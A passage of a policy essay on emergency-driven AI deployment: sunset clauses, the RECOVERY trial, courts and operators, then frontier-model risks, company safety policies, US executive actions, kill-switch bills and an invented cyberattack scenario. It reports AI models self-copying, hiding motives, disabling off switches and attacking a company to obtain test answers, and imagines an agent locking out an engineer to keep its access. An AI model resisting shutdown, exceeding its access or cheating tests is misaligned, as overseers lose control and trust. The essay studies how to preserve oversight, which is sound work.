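Section 702 then lapsed in June 2026, after Congress failed to agree even on a temporary extension (ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026)). Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported a month later that lawmakers seemed in no rush to restore it. So a sunset clause can end even a power that officials call vital. But Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires Because Donald Trump Tried To Tie It* (2026) blames the lapse on Trump's attempt to link the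 renewal to a voting bill he could not pass. Similarly, the French camera trial lapsed in 2025 because its supporters had attached its renewal to an unrelated transport bill. Neither tool seems to have lapsed because it was judged not to work.

Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finds that American state sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and lawmakers must actively choose renewal. The underlying study used data from 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, and the most consistent gains came from clauses that put a whole agency at risk. Clauses on individual rules helped only when they forced legislators to conduct a real review.

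France's parliament agreed to extend the camera trial to 2030 without waiting for the next evaluation. The deadline for that evaluation was probably 30 September 2027, fourteen months after parliament agreed to the extension. That date was in the bill that had extended the trial to the end of 2027, and it appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° CL45* (2025). The deputy who reviewed the earlier extension had told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that an experiment should not go on forever.

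### Evaluators who start before the event

The independent evaluators in Cardiff and Paris, who worked during and after the events, produced most of what outsiders know about those systems, but too late to affect how anyone used them at the events. The RECOVERY trial, also outside AI, had independent review much sooner. It tested drugs on Covid-19 patients in British hospitals, and its independent monitoring committee first met twelve days after the first patient joined.

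Researchers began writing the plan for the RECOVERY trial on 9 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*). A computer randomly assigned patients to usual care or to one of four drugs, with two patients getting usual care for every one on a given drug. Because assignment was random, a clear difference in deaths between patients on a drug and those getting usual care was good evidence that the drug had caused it.

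By 8 June the trial had 11,303 patients, of whom 6,425 were in the comparison that tested dexamethasone, a cheap steroid (*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*). The result came eight days later. Among patients on ventilators, about 29 percent of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41 percent of those not given it. The trial had also found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths.

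RECOVERY could move this quickly because it required little work from busy doctors. They filled in a one-page form when a patient joined and another at the end, and staff needed only 20 minutes of training, as Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*. The researchers used patients' National Health Service numbers to find deaths and other outcomes in existing records. The design drew on a heart attack trial from the 1980s. Another trial, REMAP-CAP, had signed up hospitals before the pandemic. Its team met to discuss the new virus on 23 January and was recruiting Covid patients by 9 March, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*. Much of the work for both trials had therefore happened before the emergency.

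The monitoring committee looked at the results every two weeks at first, while the researchers running the trial could not see them. More than once, Britain's medicines regulator asked the committee to suspend recruitment or hand over death figures for an unfinished comparison. The committee refused to release those figures because a misleading early trend might have ended a comparison too soon. Few evaluators in the AI cases had similar authority. The French committee, for example, had no say in the technical requirements.

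The trial still enrolled only about 10 to 15 percent of eligible patients, with rates at participating hospitals ranging from 3 to 80 percent, according to Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. They estimate that 2,880 more people would have survived if half of eligible patients had joined. That figure is too high, because it assumes a result on 9 April, eight days after the last patient joined, even though the trial had to count deaths over 28 days. An eight-day wait was enough in June because recruitment had slowed and most patients had joined weeks earlier.

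Random assignment is harder for a tool bought for one opening ceremony, but police could switch cameras on at randomly chosen football matches over a season and compare those matches with the rest. A Swedish trial used random assignment to test a medical device that sucks clots out of heart arteries, enrolling 7,244 patients in less than three years. It found that routine use did not reduce deaths, and Swedish doctors largely stopped using the device as a result. Weaker evidence can also turn people against a useful device. Buccheri and colleagues describe how early figures from a patient registry suggested that a new kind of heart stent increased deaths. Its share of stent use in Sweden fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent in two years, but long-term trials did not confirm the danger.

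### Data protection authorities and courts

France's data protection authority intervened two years before the Olympics, so the government had to either pass a law on AI video surveillance or run a legal risk. Hamburg's commissioner had the stronger power to order deletion, but used it only after police had been searching the database for nine months.

Courts also struggle with timing. Before an event, people who object to a system seldom have evidence of harm, and a judge may accept that stopping it would cause chaos, as happened in *Kraus v. Cegavske*. Afterwards, there may be evidence, but the event is over. Edward Bridges won his appeal three years after the Cardiff final, so the ruling mainly helped people who passed police cameras later. The French Constitutional Council avoided this problem because it could review the Olympic law before anyone used it.

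Even when courts rule quickly, they usually decide whether a system is lawful, not how often it is wrong, as in *Kraus* and the London facial recognition case. But since Bridges's appeal, British law has required police to look for bias. Legislators could also require them to check accuracy, which would give judges a reason to ask for the figures.

### Operators who declined to rely on the tool

Operators are the fastest safeguard when a tool's errors are hidden from the public, because they can act during the event. Operators in Cardiff and Paris did this, and doctors in Michigan held back the Epic score in much the same way.

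The people who refused to use the software all had another way to do the job. Clark County's registrar believed he had none, which made it much harder to refuse. Operators also need time, which the officer on duty in Cannes and the Israeli officers checking Lavender's names did not have. A promise that a human will check every alert is therefore weak unless someone has worked out how many alerts there will be and what the human will do if the software is useless.

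### Public exposure

Public ridicule led to Lucie's closure in two days, and bad publicity helped bring about limits on Microsoft's chatbot within ten days. No court or regulator in these cases acted that fast, but people can only complain about mistakes they can see.

The public can also learn of hidden failures from records, though more slowly, as it did from Tampa's system logs. The secrecy around Maven and Lavender prevents that kind of check, so outsiders depend on leaks and anonymous officers.

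### Are these cases typical?

Failures are easier to find than successes, because a system that lets people into a stadium without trouble rarely leads to a court case or a parliamentary inquiry. These cases could therefore make events look more dangerous than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 hosts rush a system into use, and it fails badly in 10 places and works well enough in 90. If journalists write about 8 of the failures and 4 of the successes, two thirds of the published cases will be failures, although the true share is a tenth.

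Refusals are even harder to find. Duke Health decided against using Covid prediction models, and most Premier League clubs have operated without facial recognition. Officials who turned down a vendor before a tournament probably left no public record.

Other biases make failures look rarer than they are. Vendors advertise their successes, as Epic did in April 2020, and armies can keep their failures secret. The best-documented systems also come from places with open-records laws, independent evaluators or active courts. Hosts with none of these may have had worse failures that nobody recorded. The cases therefore help explain how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

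The cases also differ in how much the event mattered. The evidence that it mattered is strongest for Athens, Cardiff, Clearview in Ukraine and Clark County's signature machine, where the event or emergency was the main reason for adopting the tool. In Gaza and at the Paris Olympics, the event did more to change the rules than to create demand for the software. For GPT-4o, the claim that Google's conference determined the release date rests largely on a lawsuit.

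The available evidence suggests that the events explain much less about Hamburg's database, Tampa's street cameras, Lucie, SAVE, Maven and Kansas City's buses. The pandemic also does not explain why American hospitals had adopted Epic's score untested, so a rule that applied only in emergencies would have come too late for those hospitals.

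## What future emergencies and races could do to the deployment of advanced AI

The cameras, risk scores and signature checkers in the earlier cases each did a narrow job, and most only made recommendations. *Frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can do many jobs and increasingly do them without human approval. In an emergency, officials, like the Olympic hosts, will fear leaving such a tool unused, and the people checking its work will again run out of time. But several safeguards that limited the harm from older systems will be weaker.

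### What frontier models change

In Paris, evaluators could check the Olympic software against its eight listed uses, and they found it good at spotting intruders and bad at spotting fires. Nobody can write a complete list of uses for a frontier model. An agency might use the same model to translate documents in January and to search a network for hackers in March, and good translations are weak evidence that it can find hackers. If the agency gave the model a new job in a crisis, it would be deploying a system untested for that job, even if its staff had used the model every day for a year.

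Human checks also change when the model is an *AI agent*, which takes actions through other software instead of only answering questions. At the Cardiff final, operators rejected most of the 2,297 wrong matches before any officer stopped anyone. If the software had been able to act on its own, each false alert could have led it to act against the wrong person. Rare targets cause the same problem on computer networks as in crowds, because almost all network traffic is harmless.

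The public may not see the riskiest deployments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, for example for AI research. A race between companies could therefore lead to premature deployment months before any launch, with no outside users to notice mistakes as they did with Lucie. Stix and colleagues want companies to test a model for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before their own staff use it. They also propose a board and a separate team to supervise internal use. Such supervision is already needed, because one of OpenAI's internal models got past its security safeguards and reached the internet in 2026.

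Whether anyone can withdraw a frontier model depends largely on who holds its weights. Anthropic was able to take two models offline within hours in June 2026 because they ran on computers it controlled. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Withdrawal can also be harder when users have come to depend on a model, as the Pentagon did on Claude. A capable model may also resist being switched off. According to Semafor, AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the off switch.

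### Could war lead to loss of control?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that civil wars, proxy wars and other wars involving smaller states or armed groups could make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. They define loss of control as an AI system pursuing goals its operators cannot reliably predict, restrain or override. Most research on AI and war deals with direct conflict between great powers.

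If the safer version of a model is slower or less capable, or has to ask for permission more often, a government that is losing territory every week will be more willing than one at peace to use the riskier version. If that version is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended, the government may have connected a misaligned system to its military command or supply network.

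War also makes it tempting to give AI wider powers. A state in a long war loses officials and money, and AI can take over some intelligence, administrative and planning work. Access to internal messages would help a misaligned system understand its situation, and authority to issue orders would let it act on its goals. If the system no longer needed human approval, any harmful behaviour could go unnoticed for longer.

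Kempkey and colleagues argue that war makes such failures harder to detect and correct. Leaders who think an early lead in military AI will decide the war may build the AI into infrastructure they can't easily replace. Systems belonging to several armies and militias will also affect one another, so a failure can arise even if each system works as intended. Outsiders may not hear about the failure or be able to trace it to an AI system. Even if they do, they may have no legal right or safe way to reach the computers.

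Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that safer models may turn out to perform just as well as riskier ones, in which case haste would not favour the riskier ones. Commanders may become more cautious about unpredictable systems when a mistake could lose a battle. AI could strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption, and satellite images and AI monitoring could make a war zone easier to observe. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether war would add much to the pressure from ordinary competition over AI. Their whole argument assumes that smaller states or armed groups will get hold of highly capable models.

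For these reasons they call this the "most speculative" of their three hypotheses. The other two are that smaller wars make great-power war more likely and that they make catastrophic terrorism more harmful. They break down the risk in those two into factors such as the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, but decline to do so for loss of control because it would give a false impression of precision. They describe haste as "plausible and likely" in one place and "plausible but highly conditional" in another. The second description fits their evidence better.

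The wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran offer some support for the claims about haste and detection. Israeli officers reportedly stopped examining the evidence behind Lavender's names, and reviews after strikes rarely included an attempt to count the dead. But there is no sign that any of these systems pursued its own goals, so the wars are evidence of hurried and careless use, not of loss of control. Israel and the United States also have large, well-funded armed forces, so they are a poor test of what an exhausted government would do. Ukraine is a closer match because it expanded its use of Clearview during a long war, but Clearview is a face search engine and has no power to issue orders.

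### Company rules that loosen when rivals advance

Many of the limits on frontier models are rules that companies write for themselves. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Critics quickly objected to the clause, according to Fortune (2025).

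Such a clause can reasonably be defended, because one company's restraint prevents less harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the clause's conditions, probably while losing customers to the rival. Outsiders could easily check only whether it had kept its promise to make a public announcement. And if several companies had similar clauses, each could justify loosening its rules by citing the last company that did. The whole industry might then become less safe even if every company stayed slightly safer than its worst competitor.

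Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause. The first version of its policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The new policy includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and its change log lists four further revisions by 8 July (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). Frequent revision lets a company correct a bad rule, but also lets it remove an inconvenient one during a race. A company can still choose to wait, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model that November.

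OpenAI's clause about rivals applies only if another developer has released a high-risk system, so a war or a cyberattack alone would not trigger it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed for a substantial loosening of the rules in an emergency, in consultation with governments, if, for example, a rogue state's reckless AI development threatened an imminent global catastrophe. The appendix in the 2026 policy is about competitors. Even without an emergency exception, a company that can rewrite its policy at any time can change course in a crisis.

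### The American order of June 2026

The American government's rules for new models are voluntary on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on these rules authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

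The order contains no emergency exception, but one is hardly necessary, because a company in a hurry can decline to take part and a government that wants a model quickly can finish its review well before the thirty-day maximum. The test covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous in some other way could fail to qualify. And because early access is tied to a planned release, a model that its developer uses only internally might never go through the process.

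Just Security nevertheless considers the test a sound basis for a compulsory system, because it could show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. It criticises the administration for leaving participation voluntary. In May, Trump had called off the signing of an earlier draft hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could still force a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict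 access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. According to the government's account, given by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner got around the model's safeguards and obtained help with a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but uncertain, partly because using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export. He added that restrictions on foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

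Export control law also has an emergency shortcut, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. This is useful if a model is about to cause a disaster, but it also makes it easy for the government to act without good evidence or to punish a company for other reasons, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

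Anthropic got its models back on 1 July, but the episode seems to have affected its competitors. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government had approved a broad release by 8 July, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. By October, when Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had completed its voluntary framework but not published it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The public therefore can't tell whether the framework has an exception for emergencies.

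The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gives military and intelligence agencies separate instructions. They must make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", but they must also test them. The memorandum allows waivers of up to a year, which could cover "operational imperatives". A waiver lets an agency keep working with a company whose contract it would otherwise have to end, but does not excuse the agency from testing.

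The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This is understandable, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a defence system during a battle. But it rules out a safeguard that worked for Lucie and for Microsoft's chatbot, whose makers could step in themselves. Somebody in the government therefore has to be able to stop a faulty system.

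### When alarm restricts deployment

Emergencies do not always speed up deployment. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

Governments took the warning seriously. The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to the Mythos announcement, and the European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic to get access to the model, according to PPC Land. But the public soon got a similar model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

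The alarm sped up deployment for the organisations that Anthropic selected, which got a powerful new tool before everyone else. The executive order could have a similar effect, because it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These places need better security, but many will have few people who can check what the tools do.

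In an emergency, people are likely to hold a model back if they fear the model itself, as with Mythos, and to rush to deploy it if they fear an enemy or a disease that it might help them fight. An attack by hackers using AI would create both fears, so officials might keep a model from the public and give it control of a power company's network in the same week.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in June, people using it to protect their software also lost access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that tight control of access leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington with little say. It also argues that attention to frontier models may distract from basic security, such as proper login checks.

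A crisis might also bring cooperation between rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Within days a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to shut them down (Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, a moment when events give existing proposals a chance to advance.

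Cooperation between governments would be harder, since each may hope to gain from moving first. Concern about China can quickly stop even a modest safety measure, as the May draft of the American order shows. A scare shared by two countries could lead them to cooperate, but it could equally well lead them to race each other.

### An invented cyberattack

A hypothetical case shows where haste could do damage and where someone could still prevent it. On a Monday evening, hackers using AI break into the computers of a country's hospitals and water companies, moving faster than the staff can follow. The national cyber agency has ten analysts available and access to a frontier model whose agents can find intruders and shut them out. Within days, the government gives the agents control of network defence.

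| When | Decision | Check that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Monday night | Whether to use the agents, and which model | A list of models the agency has already tested on copies of these networks |
| Tuesday | What the agents can see and change | Only the access they need, with no power over backups, activity logs or their own permissions |
| Wednesday | Whether they can act without approval | Automatic action only where staff can quickly undo it |
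| Friday | Whether to extend them to the electricity grid | Planted break-ins, and a count of harmless users they blocked |
| Second Monday | Whether to stop them after strange behaviour | A named officer with a separate off switch and a rehearsed fallback |
| Day 30 | Whether to keep them | Access that ends automatically unless an outside reviewer renews it |

By Wednesday the agents are proposing 600 actions an hour. An analyst needs two minutes to check one, so ten analysts can check 300 an hour, and the queue grows by 300 every hour. Someone will soon suggest dropping the checks, as happened with Lavender. A better solution is to sort the actions. If 450 of the 600 are as minor as disconnecting a single laptop, the agents can take those without review. The analysts can then spend four minutes on each of the other 150. Deciding what counts as minor is difficult, because a laptop in an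 operating theatre may be running something important. The agency could list such machines before any attack, but it is unlikely to make a good list during one.

On Friday, detected attacks are down by 80 percent, and ministers want to put the agents in charge of the electricity grid as well. The agents might have caused the drop, but the hackers might also have left or learned to avoid detection. The agency could investigate in an hour by staging harmless break-ins and counting how many the agents find, much like leaving a bag on a station platform to test the Paris cameras. Success on a hospital network would still be weak evidence that the agents can safely run the grid, where blocking the wrong command could cut off a city's power.

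Then, on the second Monday, an agent locks out an engineer who was trying to reduce its access. It might have mistaken the engineer for a hacker with a stolen password, since the two would look much the same, or it might be protecting its own access, which would be far more serious. The officer in charge can't find out which within a few minutes. If switching off the agents would leave the hospitals with no defence, the officer will probably leave them on. A fallback, such as an older model with fewer powers or a plan to disconnect the most important machines by hand, would let the officer switch the agents off first and investigate afterwards.

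By day 30 the analysts may have gone back to their old jobs, and some of the hospitals may have cancelled their previous security contracts. Removing the agents would then be expensive, even if nobody had decided to keep them.

### What a delay would cost

It would be wrong to assume that the agency should always test first. Suppose the attack costs the country $100 million a day and the agents would halve the damage. Three days of testing would then cost $150 million. Suppose also that the agents have a 10 percent chance of causing a serious failure themselves, and that testing would reduce this to 4 percent. Testing then removes 6 percentage points of risk, so it is worth the delay only if a serious failure would cost more than $2.5 billion, because

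0.06 × $2.5 billion = $150 million.

Locking hospital staff out of their records for a morning would probably cost much less than that, but a long national power cut could cost far more. The same delay for testing could therefore be foolish for a hospital's network and essential for a power grid's. The comparison is harder when lives are at risk, since a hospital under attack may have to turn patients away while the testers work.

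The agency can reduce the cost of testing by giving the agents limited powers in the meantime. If they can provide 60 percent of the benefit using only actions that staff can undo, withholding their other powers for three days costs $60 million. Testing is then worthwhile if a serious failure would cost more than $1 billion, assuming the limited powers carry little risk. If the agency has already run the test before the attack, testing doesn't delay deployment.

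### Preparing in advance

This is the main reason to prepare tests and authorisations before an emergency. The United States has begun some of this work. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for a special test range if funding allowed. The hacking test under the executive order is less useful here because it measures how dangerous a model would be to others, and a model that is excellent at breaking into a hospital's network can still be unreliable at defending it.

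Advance tests also go out of date. Developers release new models every few months, so the model an agency has tested may be a generation or two behind when an attack comes. Officials will want the newest one, especially if the attackers have it. A sensible rule would be to start with the tested model and switch only if it is clearly failing, since a weaker system with known faults is easier to supervise. Agencies could also repeat the most important tests on each new release, though this would take staff from other work.

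Limits on a model's actions can reduce harm even if nobody fully understands the model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend controlling where an AI system is used, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. They borrow an old rule from computer security, to give each user only the access a task requires. They also warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. In an emergency, therefore, nobody should widen an agent's access on its recommendation alone.

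Expiry dates could work better for an AI agent's access than they have for laws, which legislatures often renew with little debate. An agency can set a password or digital key to stop working after a week, so that somebody has to act to keep the agent running. But losing the agent in the middle of an attack could be disastrous. Requiring a decision several days before the deadline is safer, with the evidence from planted break-ins ready for whoever makes it.

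Rehearsals can reveal a lack of legal powers or staff that a written plan may hide. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, instead of trying to predict the most likely one. For example, if a model copied itself to rented computers, who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and could that agency legally order the computers' owner to shut the model down? The British government learned the danger of preparing for a single scenario during the Covid-19 pandemic, because its plans for pandemic influenza did not account for spread by people without symptoms.

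Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on crises involving loss of control, seizures of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. In most cases, they judged that governments could not use the necessary abilities in time without preparing them first. Getting institutions to act and cooperating with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the government needed 12 of the 13 abilities they assessed and had no substitute for any of those 12, so lacking one could ruin the response. These results are very tentative because the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities it had identified, with at most two people rating each. Rehearsals can also cover too narrow a range of emergencies. Of the 15 planning scenarios the American government once used for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism.

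A useful rehearsal for the invented cyberattack would include switching the agents off. The agency could do this for an hour on an ordinary day to see whether staff can still run the network. The test would cause some disruption, and the agency would have to avoid a day when hackers were active, but discovering a missing password during the test would do much less harm than discovering it on the second Monday.

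Somebody also needs clear authority to shut down an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after certain serious incidents. These include interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would also be asked to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system down, removing one of its abilities or restoring an earlier version, and to take account of the risk to essential services. This process is much clearer than the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

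The bill would not fully solve the problem in the invented case. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems, so it would not cover an agency running a model on its own computers. It also gives the power to the department responsible for defending civilian government networks, whose leaders might have approved the agents themselves. And a company's working off switch for a model used by the armed forces would be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11.

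The officer with the switch should therefore work outside the agency that chose the agents, and should know in advance which events require a stop. Otherwise the officer faces the same lopsided blame as an Olympic official, since everyone will know whose decision it was if the hackers return while the agents are off. A written rule that the agents must stop if they touch their own permissions, for example, would partly protect the officer. The rule would sometimes stop the agents for an innocent mistake, and the agency would have to accept that before the emergency began.
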